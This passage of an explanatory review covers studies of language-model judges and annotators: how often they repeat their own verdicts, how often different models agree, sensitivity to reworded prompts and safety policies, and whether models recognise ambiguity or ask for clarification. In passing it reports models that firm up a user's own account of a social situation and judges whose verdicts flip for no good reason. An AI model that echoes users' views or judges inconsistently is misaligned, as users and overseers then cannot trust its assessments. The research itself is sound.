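In Yagubyan's study, each judge's runs matched its own most common verdict 86 per cent of the time on average, but the two judges' most common verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 tasks (76 per cent).

These two figures measure slightly different things. Two single runs of the same judge would match less than 86 per cent of the time, probably around 80 per cent. The comparison between judges uses the majority verdict from 50 runs, which removes most of the chance variation. Running either judge more often would make its verdict more certain but wouldn't make the two judges agree more. The study is small, and both judges come from OpenAI, so models from different companies might disagree more.

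The persuasion study supports this with more models and over 6,000 replies. Every model except MiniMax-M2.5 had a kappa of at least 0.739 with itself, but the kappas between different models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548. The lowest was between GLM-4.7 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Their published error rates imply that GLM-4.7 judged about 33 per cent of the replies persuasive and Gemini about 80 per cent. The two models seem to apply different standards for what counts as a change of mind, each fairly consistently. Something similar could happen with sentiment if one model needed much stronger language than another before it called a message negative.

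Differences like these can change the conclusions of research. Economists often have a language model rate how far AI could take over or speed up the tasks in each occupation. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three frontier models the same tasks and scoring guide. The models' average ratings differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between them was as low as 57 per cent. In one analysis of American counties, the estimated effect of AI ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive depending on which model supplied the ratings. A co-author's article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, adds that the share of occupations rated highly exposed ranged from 14 to 51 per cent. Neither the paper's summary nor the article gives figures for how consistent each model was with itself, so some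 of the gap could be noise. However, random changes in individual ratings would mostly cancel out in an average over many tasks.

Yin and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from several models, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Comparing models can also help identify items that need a closer look. In *Jagged Judges*, the verdicts most likely to change under pressure were those on which the nine judges had disagreed from the start. Disagreement among the judges correlated with these changes at an average strength of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for how consistently a single judge had repeated its own verdict. A researcher who can make only a few extra runs may therefore learn more by asking several models once than by asking one model several times.

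## Whether models waver on the texts that divide people

If a model changes its verdicts because texts are ambiguous, it should do so mostly on texts that also divide people, whereas an unreliable model should also change its verdicts on texts that people all read the same way. The drop in F1 on disputed posts in the Mexican election study can't distinguish between these explanations, because F1 doesn't measure whether a model changes its verdicts.

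### Ten runs on 1,400 political texts

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) used 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. Each study had its own yes-or-no question, such as whether a text was about taxes or used moral rhetoric. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled every text separately, using the same written instructions as the models. Their published agreement rates imply that they split on about 28 per cent of the texts. They did worst on the question closest to sentiment, whether a parliamentary speech used emotive rhetoric, where they agreed no more often than chance.

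Seven open-weight models then labelled each text ten times at a temperature of 1. The table shows how often a model changed its label at least once.

| Model | Texts the coders agreed on | Texts that divided them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
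| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

GPT-OSS-20B, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B clearly changed more often on the texts that divided people. For the other four models, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the contrast may come from how hard each study's question is, rather than from the individual texts. Disputed texts come mostly from the harder studies, where models tended to change their labels more. A model that labels emotive rhetoric inconsistently in general would therefore seem to waver on disputed texts in particular.

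Wavering also didn't mean that a model labelled poorly. On the seven questions where the coders agreed most closely, every model except Mistral 7B agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B both met that standard, but GPT-OSS-20B changed its label on 20 times as many disputed texts as Gemma 3 27B did.

### Why a steady model gives no warning

A researcher without human labels could look for ambiguous texts by running a model ten times on each text and picking out those on which its label changes. With GPT-OSS-20B, this method finds about 40 per cent of the disputed texts, and roughly six in ten of the texts it picks out are disputed. With Gemma 3 27B, it misses 98 per cent of the disputed texts. Gemma's label stays the same across all ten runs for nearly every text, so ten identical answers from it are little evidence that a text is clear.

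Gemma 3 27B changed its label at least once in ten runs on only 2 per cent of the disputed texts, where one of the three coders disagreed with the other two. A model that gave one label a 99 per cent chance on every text would change on about 10 per cent of them, so Gemma must have given its label more than a 99 per cent chance on most of the disputed texts.

Changing the instructions revealed some instability that repetition had missed. Nakamura and colleagues wrote 64 versions of each prompt by including or leaving out six parts, such as the definition of the concept and the rules for applying it. On the seven questions with better human agreement, Gemma 3 27B labelled 16 per cent of disputed texts and 6 per cent of agreed ones differently under two randomly chosen versions. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B were almost the same, although repetition had shown no difference between disputed and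 agreed texts for that model. Mistral 7B was the only model that was no more sensitive to the prompt on disputed texts than on agreed ones.

This test is looser than the rewording experiments because leaving out the definition slightly changes the question, and a model may reasonably give a different answer for a borderline text. The test is therefore less useful for measuring unreliability, but it can still help find borderline texts.

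Models also disagree with each other more often on the texts that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label every text once. Two models picked at random disagreed on roughly a quarter of the disputed texts but fewer than a tenth of the agreed ones. Specialists in two of the subjects also labelled 20 texts each. They agreed on 93 per cent of the texts where the models agreed most, and on 60 per cent of those where the models agreed least. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the models were divided over texts that are hard even for experts.

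A researcher can then carry this ambiguity through to the final result instead of forcing a label on every text. Let Y be 1 for a text labelled "yes" and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 for an ambiguous text and 0 otherwise. With N texts, the share that should be labelled "yes" lies between

lowest share = Σ (1 − A)Y / N

and

highest share = lowest share + ΣA / N

If 300 of 1,000 posts are clearly negative and another 150 are ambiguous, between 30 and 45 per cent are negative. This range is valid only if the labels on the clear texts are right. Nakamura and colleagues propose using disagreement between models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, and correcting the estimate with a random sample that people check.

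### Verdicts on everyday quarrels

Variation in a model's verdicts on the same text can also predict which verdicts will change when somebody rewrites the text. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The four models' possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

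Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were small edits: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant one. Two changed the narration, one by retelling the story in the third person and the other by keeping the first person but removing the forum's jargon. The other six added a line meant to shift the blame, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two people checked 100 rewrites and found that all preserved the central conflict.

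The table shows how much each model varied on the original posts and how often its verdict changed after a rewrite. Normalised entropy comes from 15 runs on each of 200 posts, at a temperature of 0.4.

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | proprietary | proprietary | open | open |
| Average normalised entropy | 0.043 | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
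| Posts on which three runs didn't all match | 3.9% | 6.2% | 9.8% | 13.4% |
| Changed after small edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| Changed after new narration | 17.2% | 22.8% | 30.2% | 27.0% |
| Changed after added persuasion | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% |

To test whether entropy predicts these changes, van Nuenen and Sachdeva calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted changes from the verdict in run 1, so no run was used for both. Across the four models, the correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The range in the abstract is higher (0.37 to 0.71), but the estimate from separate runs is safer.

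At an entropy of about 0.05, the predicted chance of a change was 15 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. At 0.4, the entropy when a model gives one verdict ten times and another five times, the chance was 35 to 55 per cent. Entropy is useful for choosing which posts to check first, but many changes still occur in posts with low entropy. Even for DeepSeek V3, with a correlation of 0.49, entropy accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between posts.

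As with Gemma, the prediction was weakest for the steadiest model, GPT-4.1. It nearly always repeated its verdict, so its entropy was close to zero for most posts and was of little use for telling fragile verdicts from firm ones.

GPT-4.1 didn't stay steady when the format changed either. On 100 original posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which normally holds a developer's instructions, changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 per cent of Claude's. The sample gave each kind of verdict equal weight, so the rates would probably be lower for a typical set of posts.

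van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the small edits as noise because their overall change rate, 7.5 per cent, falls within the models' range of self-disagreement, 4 to 13 per cent. But that range counts a post if any of three runs differs, while the change rate compares a single run with the usual verdict. A single run would differ less often, so the small edits probably had some effect. For GPT-4.1, they changed nearly twice as many verdicts as even the more generous noise figure.

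Across all the rewrites, models changed 54.0 per cent of verdicts that blamed no one and 50.6 per cent of those that blamed everyone, but only 8.9 per cent of those that blamed the other person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this difference as a sign of real moral ambiguity. However, the categories are the models' own verdicts, so they don't show whether people disagreed about the same posts. Blaming the other person was also by far the most common verdict, and a model that tends to switch to its most common answer will change its rarer verdicts more often.

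### Justified and unjustified changes

In one of the Reddit posts, a man questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The new line adds no fact about the quarrel, but it shows he no longer doubts himself, so a reader could reasonably judge him more harshly.

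A change in a model's verdict is hard to justify when the case is clear and the rewrite keeps the same meaning, but easier when the rewrite adds something relevant or people could reasonably defend either verdict. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) sorted changes this way in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. Their judge models read a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then decided whether the agent had behaved safely.

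They kept the record fixed and rewrote the policy. Three kinds of rewrite kept its meaning: rearranging sentences, swapping synonyms and moving exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that the obligations, exceptions and level of risk stayed the same. Two other kinds changed its meaning slightly, for example by replacing "must not" with "should avoid".

People had already labelled some of the records under both a strict and a lenient standard. Weng and colleagues called a record clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they didn't. Two people can apply the same standard and still disagree, so ambiguity in this sense isn't quite the same as disagreement between readers.

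They counted a change as explainable if the record was ambiguous or the rewrite had shifted the policy's meaning, and as unreasonable if the record was clear and the meaning was unchanged. For the four small, cheap judges they tested, 53 to 72 per cent of changes were explainable and 18 to 43 per cent were unreasonable. The few remaining changes were borderline. They treat the unreasonable share as an upper bound, because moving an exception to the front may make a different obligation stand out. Excluding those rewrites lowers the range to 15 to 34 per cent.

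The next table separates the effect of rewriting from ordinary variation. The first column shows how often two identical requests at temperature zero got different verdicts. The next two columns show how much more often the verdict changed after rewrites that kept the meaning, in percentage points.

| Judge | Changed on repeats | Extra changes, all records | Extra changes, clear records | Unreasonable share of changes |
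|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | 3.7 | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.5 | 29% |

The third column of figures is the most useful for separating the model's influence from the text's. All four judges changed more verdicts on clear records when the policy was merely reworded, and none of these increases is likely to be due to chance. The increases were about as large on clear records as on records in general. In the benchmark that supplied the clear records, DeepSeek-V3.2's increase was 3.7 points on clear records and 3.6 on all records, while Claude Haiku 4.5's was 3.3 and 3.6. Ambiguity in the case therefore explains little of these judges' sensitivity to wording.

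In one clear case, an agent had republished a public health article. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled this safe in three identical runs and again after the policy's sentences were rearranged. When "must not" became "is prohibited from", it labelled the same behaviour unsafe, citing a copyright problem that was absent from its earlier answers.

The judges also changed their verdicts on mostly different records. For every pair of judges, both changed on fewer than a fifth of the records where at least one did. If the records were the main cause of the changes, the overlap should have been larger.

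The unreasonable share is harder to interpret because it depends on which cases the researchers included. In the full set of labelled records, half were clear and three of the five rewrites kept the meaning, so 30 per cent of all comparisons combined a clear record with an equivalent policy. A judge that changed its verdicts at random would therefore have an unreasonable share of about 30 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini, which judged the full set, had a share of 18 per cent, so its changes fell more often than chance on cases where a change was defensible. The other judges were given smaller samples, which may have had a different mix of cases.

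The share also includes changes that would have happened without rewriting. GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier judge in the study, changed slightly fewer verdicts after equivalent rewrites than on identical repeats, yet 31 per cent of its changes were unreasonable. Weng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the judge still applies the policy inconsistently. The inconsistency matters to a user who gets the wrong verdict on a clear case, but random variation explains it better than sensitivity to wording does.

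### The text's part and the model's part

If the models in the ten-run test had changed their labels on texts readers disagreed about only as often as on texts they agreed on, GPT-OSS-20B would have changed its label on about 11 per cent of all texts instead of 20, LLaMA 3.1-8B on 13 per cent instead of 18, and Mistral 7B on 12 per cent instead of 13. By this rough estimate, disagreement among readers accounts for a little under half of GPT-OSS-20B's instability, just over a quarter of LLaMA's and very little of Mistral's.

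These shares may understate or overstate the effect of ambiguity. Three people can agree on a text that a fourth would read differently, so some of the changes on agreed texts may also come from ambiguity. But a disputed text may just be harder, with unusual words or missing context, and a weak model would waver on it without identifying either reading. The entropy method described earlier could help separate these cases.

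In *Jagged Judges*, frontier models changed their two-way harmfulness verdicts more often where annotators had split than where they had been unanimous. When told that three reviewers disagreed, the models changed 37.0 per cent of verdicts in the first group and 26.6 per cent in the second.

Some of the instability may instead come from an unclear question. For one of the 14 political science studies, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on the same texts. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the longer instructions. Clearer rules may therefore help people and stronger models while making some small models less reliable.

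That is the clearest disadvantage for small models in these studies, but it comes from a single labelling task. Size made no consistent difference to wavering. Gemma 3 27B was slightly steadier than the 12B version, but Qwen2.5-14B changed its answers more often than Qwen2.5-7B on disputed texts and less often on agreed ones. That pattern makes the larger Qwen model more useful for finding ambiguous texts.

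In the moral study, proprietary models were more stable than open-weight ones when a question was repeated or the narration changed, but the study tested only two models of each kind, and both open-weight models were large. Among the safety judges, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as sensitive to equivalent rewrites as the proprietary Claude Haiku 4.5, and less sensitive than Gemini 3 Flash. None of the three studies tested both a frontier model and a small open-weight model with repeated questions about texts that had divided people, so they can't show which wavers more on ambiguous text.

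## Whether models recognise that a text has several readings

A model that almost never changes its label, like Gemma 3 27B, scores well on most measures of stability. But if a text supports two readings, a model that always gives the same one doesn't show the user the other. Models can often identify ambiguity when told to look for it, but many also report it in clear texts, and they rarely mention it when a user just wants an answer. Frontier models also tend to assume a meaning instead of asking the user to clarify, although they are more likely than small open-weight models to answer correctly for the meaning they assume.

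### The case against a single steady answer

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to models settling the meaning of contested terms. They define ambiguity collapse as a model choosing one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the deliberation and argument through which people normally settle such questions. The definition covers vague terms like "tall", whose meaning is clear but whose limits aren't, but not words that have one clearly correct sense in context.

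One of their examples is an insurance dispute that depended on whether "landscaping" covered installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Newsom consulted a chatbot about the word, which can mean making land look better, maintaining its natural features or altering the environment. A judge would normally compare these definitions and publish reasons that others could criticise or challenge on appeal. The chatbot answered yes to some prompts and no to others, with a tidy explanation each time.

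Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe several harms in this case. One, which they call a loss of alternatives, is that the judge doesn't see the other possible readings. Another, which they call normative smuggling, is that the model's choice of reading looks like a fact but involves a value judgement. The power to decide what the text means also moves from a court to the company that built the model.

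Gur-Arieh and colleagues wouldn't be satisfied with a model that always gave the same reading of a text. They discuss a study by He and colleagues, in which several models applied Anthropic's written principles for its AI to the same scenarios. The models disagreed on 85 per cent of scenarios about what benefits humanity. To remove such disagreement, He and colleagues want to make the rules more precise or restrict how models interpret them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement shows that reasonable people can read the rule differently, and that agreement between the models would only hide this.

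Many uses of language models need one consistent decision, even when a text has several readings. A moderator has to leave a post up or take it down, and should treat two people who post the same words in the same context the same way. Listing both readings of the post doesn't settle what to do with it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful, and they object only when this causes one of the harms they describe. Their paper is a conceptual argument, so it doesn't measure how often choosing one reading causes those harms.

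They also describe a possible compromise for moderation, in which a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy and people review the cases with conflicting verdicts. However, the safety judges that Weng and colleagues tested were about as sensitive to rewording on clear cases as on cases in general, so this system would also send people some clear cases. A very steady model would send them few cases of any kind.

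### Ambiguous social situations

Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, tested how models respond when there isn't enough evidence to tell what another person meant. They wrote 24 questions about romance, teachers, workplaces and friendships, and put them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. By their count, only 9 of the 72 responses acknowledged the uncertainty, avoided settling on one interpretation and gave no advice that assumed one.

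The other responses closed the question in four ways, often combining several of them.

| How the response closed the question | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It built the user's account into a firmer one | 20 | A date laughed all evening but didn't mention meeting again, and Gemini saw "a strong possibility" of interest |
| It replaced the user's account with another firm one | 9 | Claude answered that a student worried about a teacher's opinion was "probably reading too much into it" |
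| It gave advice that assumed one reading | 63 | Gemini recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation" with a friend who hadn't repaid a debt |
| It used cautious words but still favoured one reading | 63 | Words such as "maybe" and "possibly" around a single conclusion |

These counts conflict with the headline finding that nine responses met the standard. Gemini gave advice that assumed one reading in all 24 of its responses, GPT-4o did so in 23, and Claude cautiously favoured one reading in 22. That leaves at most three responses that neither assumed nor favoured a reading. One author coded all the responses, and the paper reports no check of whether a second person would have coded them the same way.

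Half the questions were in the first person and half in the third. In one first-person question, a user says that their supervisor has been "unusually cold" in two meetings, though nothing explicit happened, and asks, "Am I overthinking this?" In a third-person question, a student reports that a teacher has become distant, and the user asks what might be going on. Across the study, models built on the user's account in 36 per cent of first-person cases and 19 per cent of third-person cases, and replaced it with another account in 8 and 17 per cent respectively. But these two example questions differ in more than viewpoint, since the first user asks for a judgement and the second for possible explanations.

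The standard is also harsh. Yuan and colleagues count Gemini's advice about the debt as closing the question, yet talking to the friend may be the best way to find out whether they forgot or are avoiding payment. The researchers also didn't ask people the same questions, and people might have offered a view too. The three models readily gave opinions, but the study can't show whether they would have recognised the other readings if a user had asked for them.

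### Finding and listing the readings

Other researchers have asked models directly about ambiguity. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, an early English test with 1,645 pairs of sentences, about a third of them ambiguous. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express a worry or break bad news, and only the second reading contradicts "The cat was not hit by a car."

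In one task, models had to write out the readings of an ambiguous sentence and judge what followed from each. Human reviewers accepted GPT-4's answers for 32 per cent of the examples they checked, ChatGPT's for 18 per cent and the open-weight LLaMA 65B's for 10 per cent. They accepted about 90 per cent of the answers written by linguists. Recognising a reading is easier than thinking of one, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't show how well the reviewers would have done on the task.

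GPT-4 also gave contradictory answers. For 76 per cent of the pairs of readings, it answered that the sentence could mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second. No AmbiEnt scores appear to have been published for newer models, so these results don't show how well today's models would do.

*Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer open-weight models on 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and clear rewrites of them. In one ambiguous sentence, Xiao Ming admires a 杜鹃 (cuckoo or azalea) on a branch. The models had to decide whether a sentence was ambiguous and, in a separate task, list its meanings. The table gives F1 for detection, averaged over ambiguous and clear sentences, and the share of the annotators' meanings that each model found.

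| Model | Detection | Detection with similar examples in the prompt | Meanings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 0.46 | 0.47 | 27% |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.36 | 0.53 | 30% |
| Gemma2 27B | 0.43 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 32% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 34% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.74 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 0.63 | 0.87 | 40% |

Wu and colleagues' conclusion that larger models do better holds when the prompt includes similar examples, and mostly holds when models list a sentence's meanings. It doesn't hold when models are simply asked whether a sentence is ambiguous. On that question, Gemma2 2B beat both larger Gemma2 models, and Qwen3 235B did worse than Qwen3 4B. The reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous.

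A BERT model with only 109 million parameters scored 0.92 on detection after training on part of the benchmark. It may have learned how these annotators wrote ambiguous sentences, much as the film-review network in Kaushik and colleagues' study learned clues unrelated to sentiment. The examples in the prompt may also have helped the larger models by showing them what the annotators counted as ambiguous.

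None of the eight models listed exactly the annotated meanings for any sentence, even when told that the sentence was ambiguous. Another language model marked the answers, and a score of zero for every model suggests that this marking was too strict or faulty. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages.

In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) also found no reliable advantage for larger models. On 5,712 Chinese phrases and sentences, Qwen2.5-14B had the best score for detecting ambiguity, 0.59, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.45. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.53 and Gemma 3 27B 0.46. Many models strongly favoured one answer regardless of the sentence, and reasoning step by step usually made their answers more balanced. Even with this reasoning, Qwen3-32B sometimes listed two readings, dismissed one as less natural and called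 the sentence unambiguous.

More capable models can find ambiguities when told how many to look for. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, a 2026 study of business decisions, planted three ambiguities in each task and required models to name exactly three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 92 per cent of them, GPT-5.1 88 per cent and the open-weight DeepSeek 3.2 83 per cent. Because every task was ambiguous, the study doesn't test whether the models can tell an ambiguous text from a clear one.

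### Fifty translations of one phrase

Mo and colleagues also tested whether models produce several readings of an ambiguous phrase, by having Qwen models translate ambiguous Chinese phrases into English 50 times each. One phrase, 保护主人的猫, can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table shows how often each model produced each reading, before and after instruction tuning. Some translations fitted neither reading.

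| Model | "The cat that protects", before | "Protect the cat", before | "The cat that protects", after | "Protect the cat", after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

After tuning, all four models would get a perfect score for repeat agreement, but the two smaller ones always chose the opposite reading from the two larger ones. Someone using only one of the models would see no sign that the phrase was ambiguous. Ochieng and colleagues suggested instruction tuning as a reason for GPT-4's stability. In this example, tuning made the models stable by removing a reading they had previously produced.

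The researchers chose this phrase as an illustration, and the average effect is less clear. They grouped each model's translations by meaning and calculated the entropy of the groups. Tuning reduced the entropy by about three-quarters, which Mo and colleagues take as a sign of overconfidence, but it also reduced the entropy for clear sentences. In the same five models, entropy was 19 to 24 per cent higher for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones before tuning, and 16 to 33 per cent higher afterwards. Tuning therefore made the translations much more uniform but did not consistently reduce the relative difference between ambiguous and clear sentences.

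### Answering instead of asking

When the user is present, a model can ask what they mean. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten GPT, Claude and Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

Most of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of ambiguous questions when they had to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But when they had to answer the questions, they almost always did so, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so in only about 5 per cent of their responses to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

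Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers, so models learn not to reveal the ambiguity they recognise. But the models may not recognise ambiguity as well as this implies. Most were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, so they may have identified many ambiguous questions partly because they called so many questions ambiguous.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with two smaller open-weight models, Phi-4 (also used in the Nairobi experiment) and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model talked to a simulated user who had one meaning in mind. The model could answer or ask a question, and the user would correct a wrong assumption. The prompt did not indicate that the request was ambiguous.

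All four models tended to answer immediately. The next table shows the results for general-knowledge questions. A clean conversation has no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions. Accuracy includes answers the model gave after a correction.

| Model | Wrong assumptions per conversation | Clean conversations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.13 | 22% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 1.07 | 23% | 31% |
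| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.88 | 31% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 32% | 63% |

Dutta and colleagues suggest that models with more clean conversations are better at inferring what the user means. But they tested each meaning of a question in a separate conversation, so 1,142 questions became 3,649 conversations. A model that always answers with one meaning and never asks can therefore be right first time in at most about 31 per cent of them. The two frontier models scored almost exactly that. Their advantage probably comes from knowing the correct answer for the meaning they chose, since the question gave no clue to which meaning the user wanted.

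Telling GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguities had mixed results. On general-knowledge questions, wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but the average conversation grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83, and accuracy fell from 63 to 60 per cent. For charts drawn from tables, the same instruction raised the share of clean conversations from 20 to 30 per cent and added only about half a turn.

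More detailed instructions worked better. Dutta and colleagues used a coding assistant to find recurring mistakes in 600 conversations and wrote rules to prevent them. With these rules, GPT-5.4 had more clean conversations on all three kinds of task, including 39 per cent on general knowledge. The simulated user answered only from a fixed list of preferences, and real users might be more or less patient with the questions.

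A small earlier test suggests that some models can ask for clarification when a text is unclear. *Integrating Domain Knowledge into Process Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on turning twelve sentences about business processes into formal rules. OpenAI's o3 asked a question or withheld a rule in nearly every unclear case, while GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek Chat produced rules anyway.

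### One label, a spread of labels or a question

Whether a response to an ambiguous text is good depends on who needs it and why. For example, the disputed Nairobi message about eating too much could express a worry or just ask a question.

A program that alerts the group's facilitator to distressed members needs one label per text and should give the same text the same label every time. The facilitator could decide in advance that possible distress counts as negative. This would also partly answer Gur-Arieh and colleagues' objection, because someone who can explain the choice would have made it openly.

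A researcher studying how young Kenyans read these messages needs a model's labels to split in about the same proportions as theirs. If half of them would label a message "negative" and half "neutral", a model that gave the same label ten times would misrepresent them. For this purpose, a stable model would produce roughly the same proportions each time someone repeats the test, even though its individual labels vary.

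Liu and colleagues argue that a spread of labels can misrepresent ambiguity. When nine people had to choose one label for the sentence about the cat, they split seven to two. Yet when people saw the possible readings of ambiguous sentences in the test, an average of about 94 per cent accepted all the correct ones. The split may therefore show which reading comes to mind first rather than which readings people think are possible. Liu and colleagues prefer a set of labels, each with the reading that supports it, such as "negative if the writer is worried, neutral if they are only curious". A spread is still useful when people agree on what a text means but judge it differently, as they may when deciding whether a comment is toxic.

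Asking the user to clarify makes sense when the user knows the answer and a wrong guess would cause harm. Wu and colleagues give the example of a customer who tells a shopping assistant to return "the phone and computer accessories". If the assistant guesses wrong, it might return the phone itself when the customer meant only phone accessories. But there is nobody to ask when a program labels thousands of stored messages, and someone who shares a friend's message may not know what the friend meant. In those cases, a model can still name both readings. Dutta and colleagues' scoring would penalise such a reply, because they treat each answer in it as a separate assumption.
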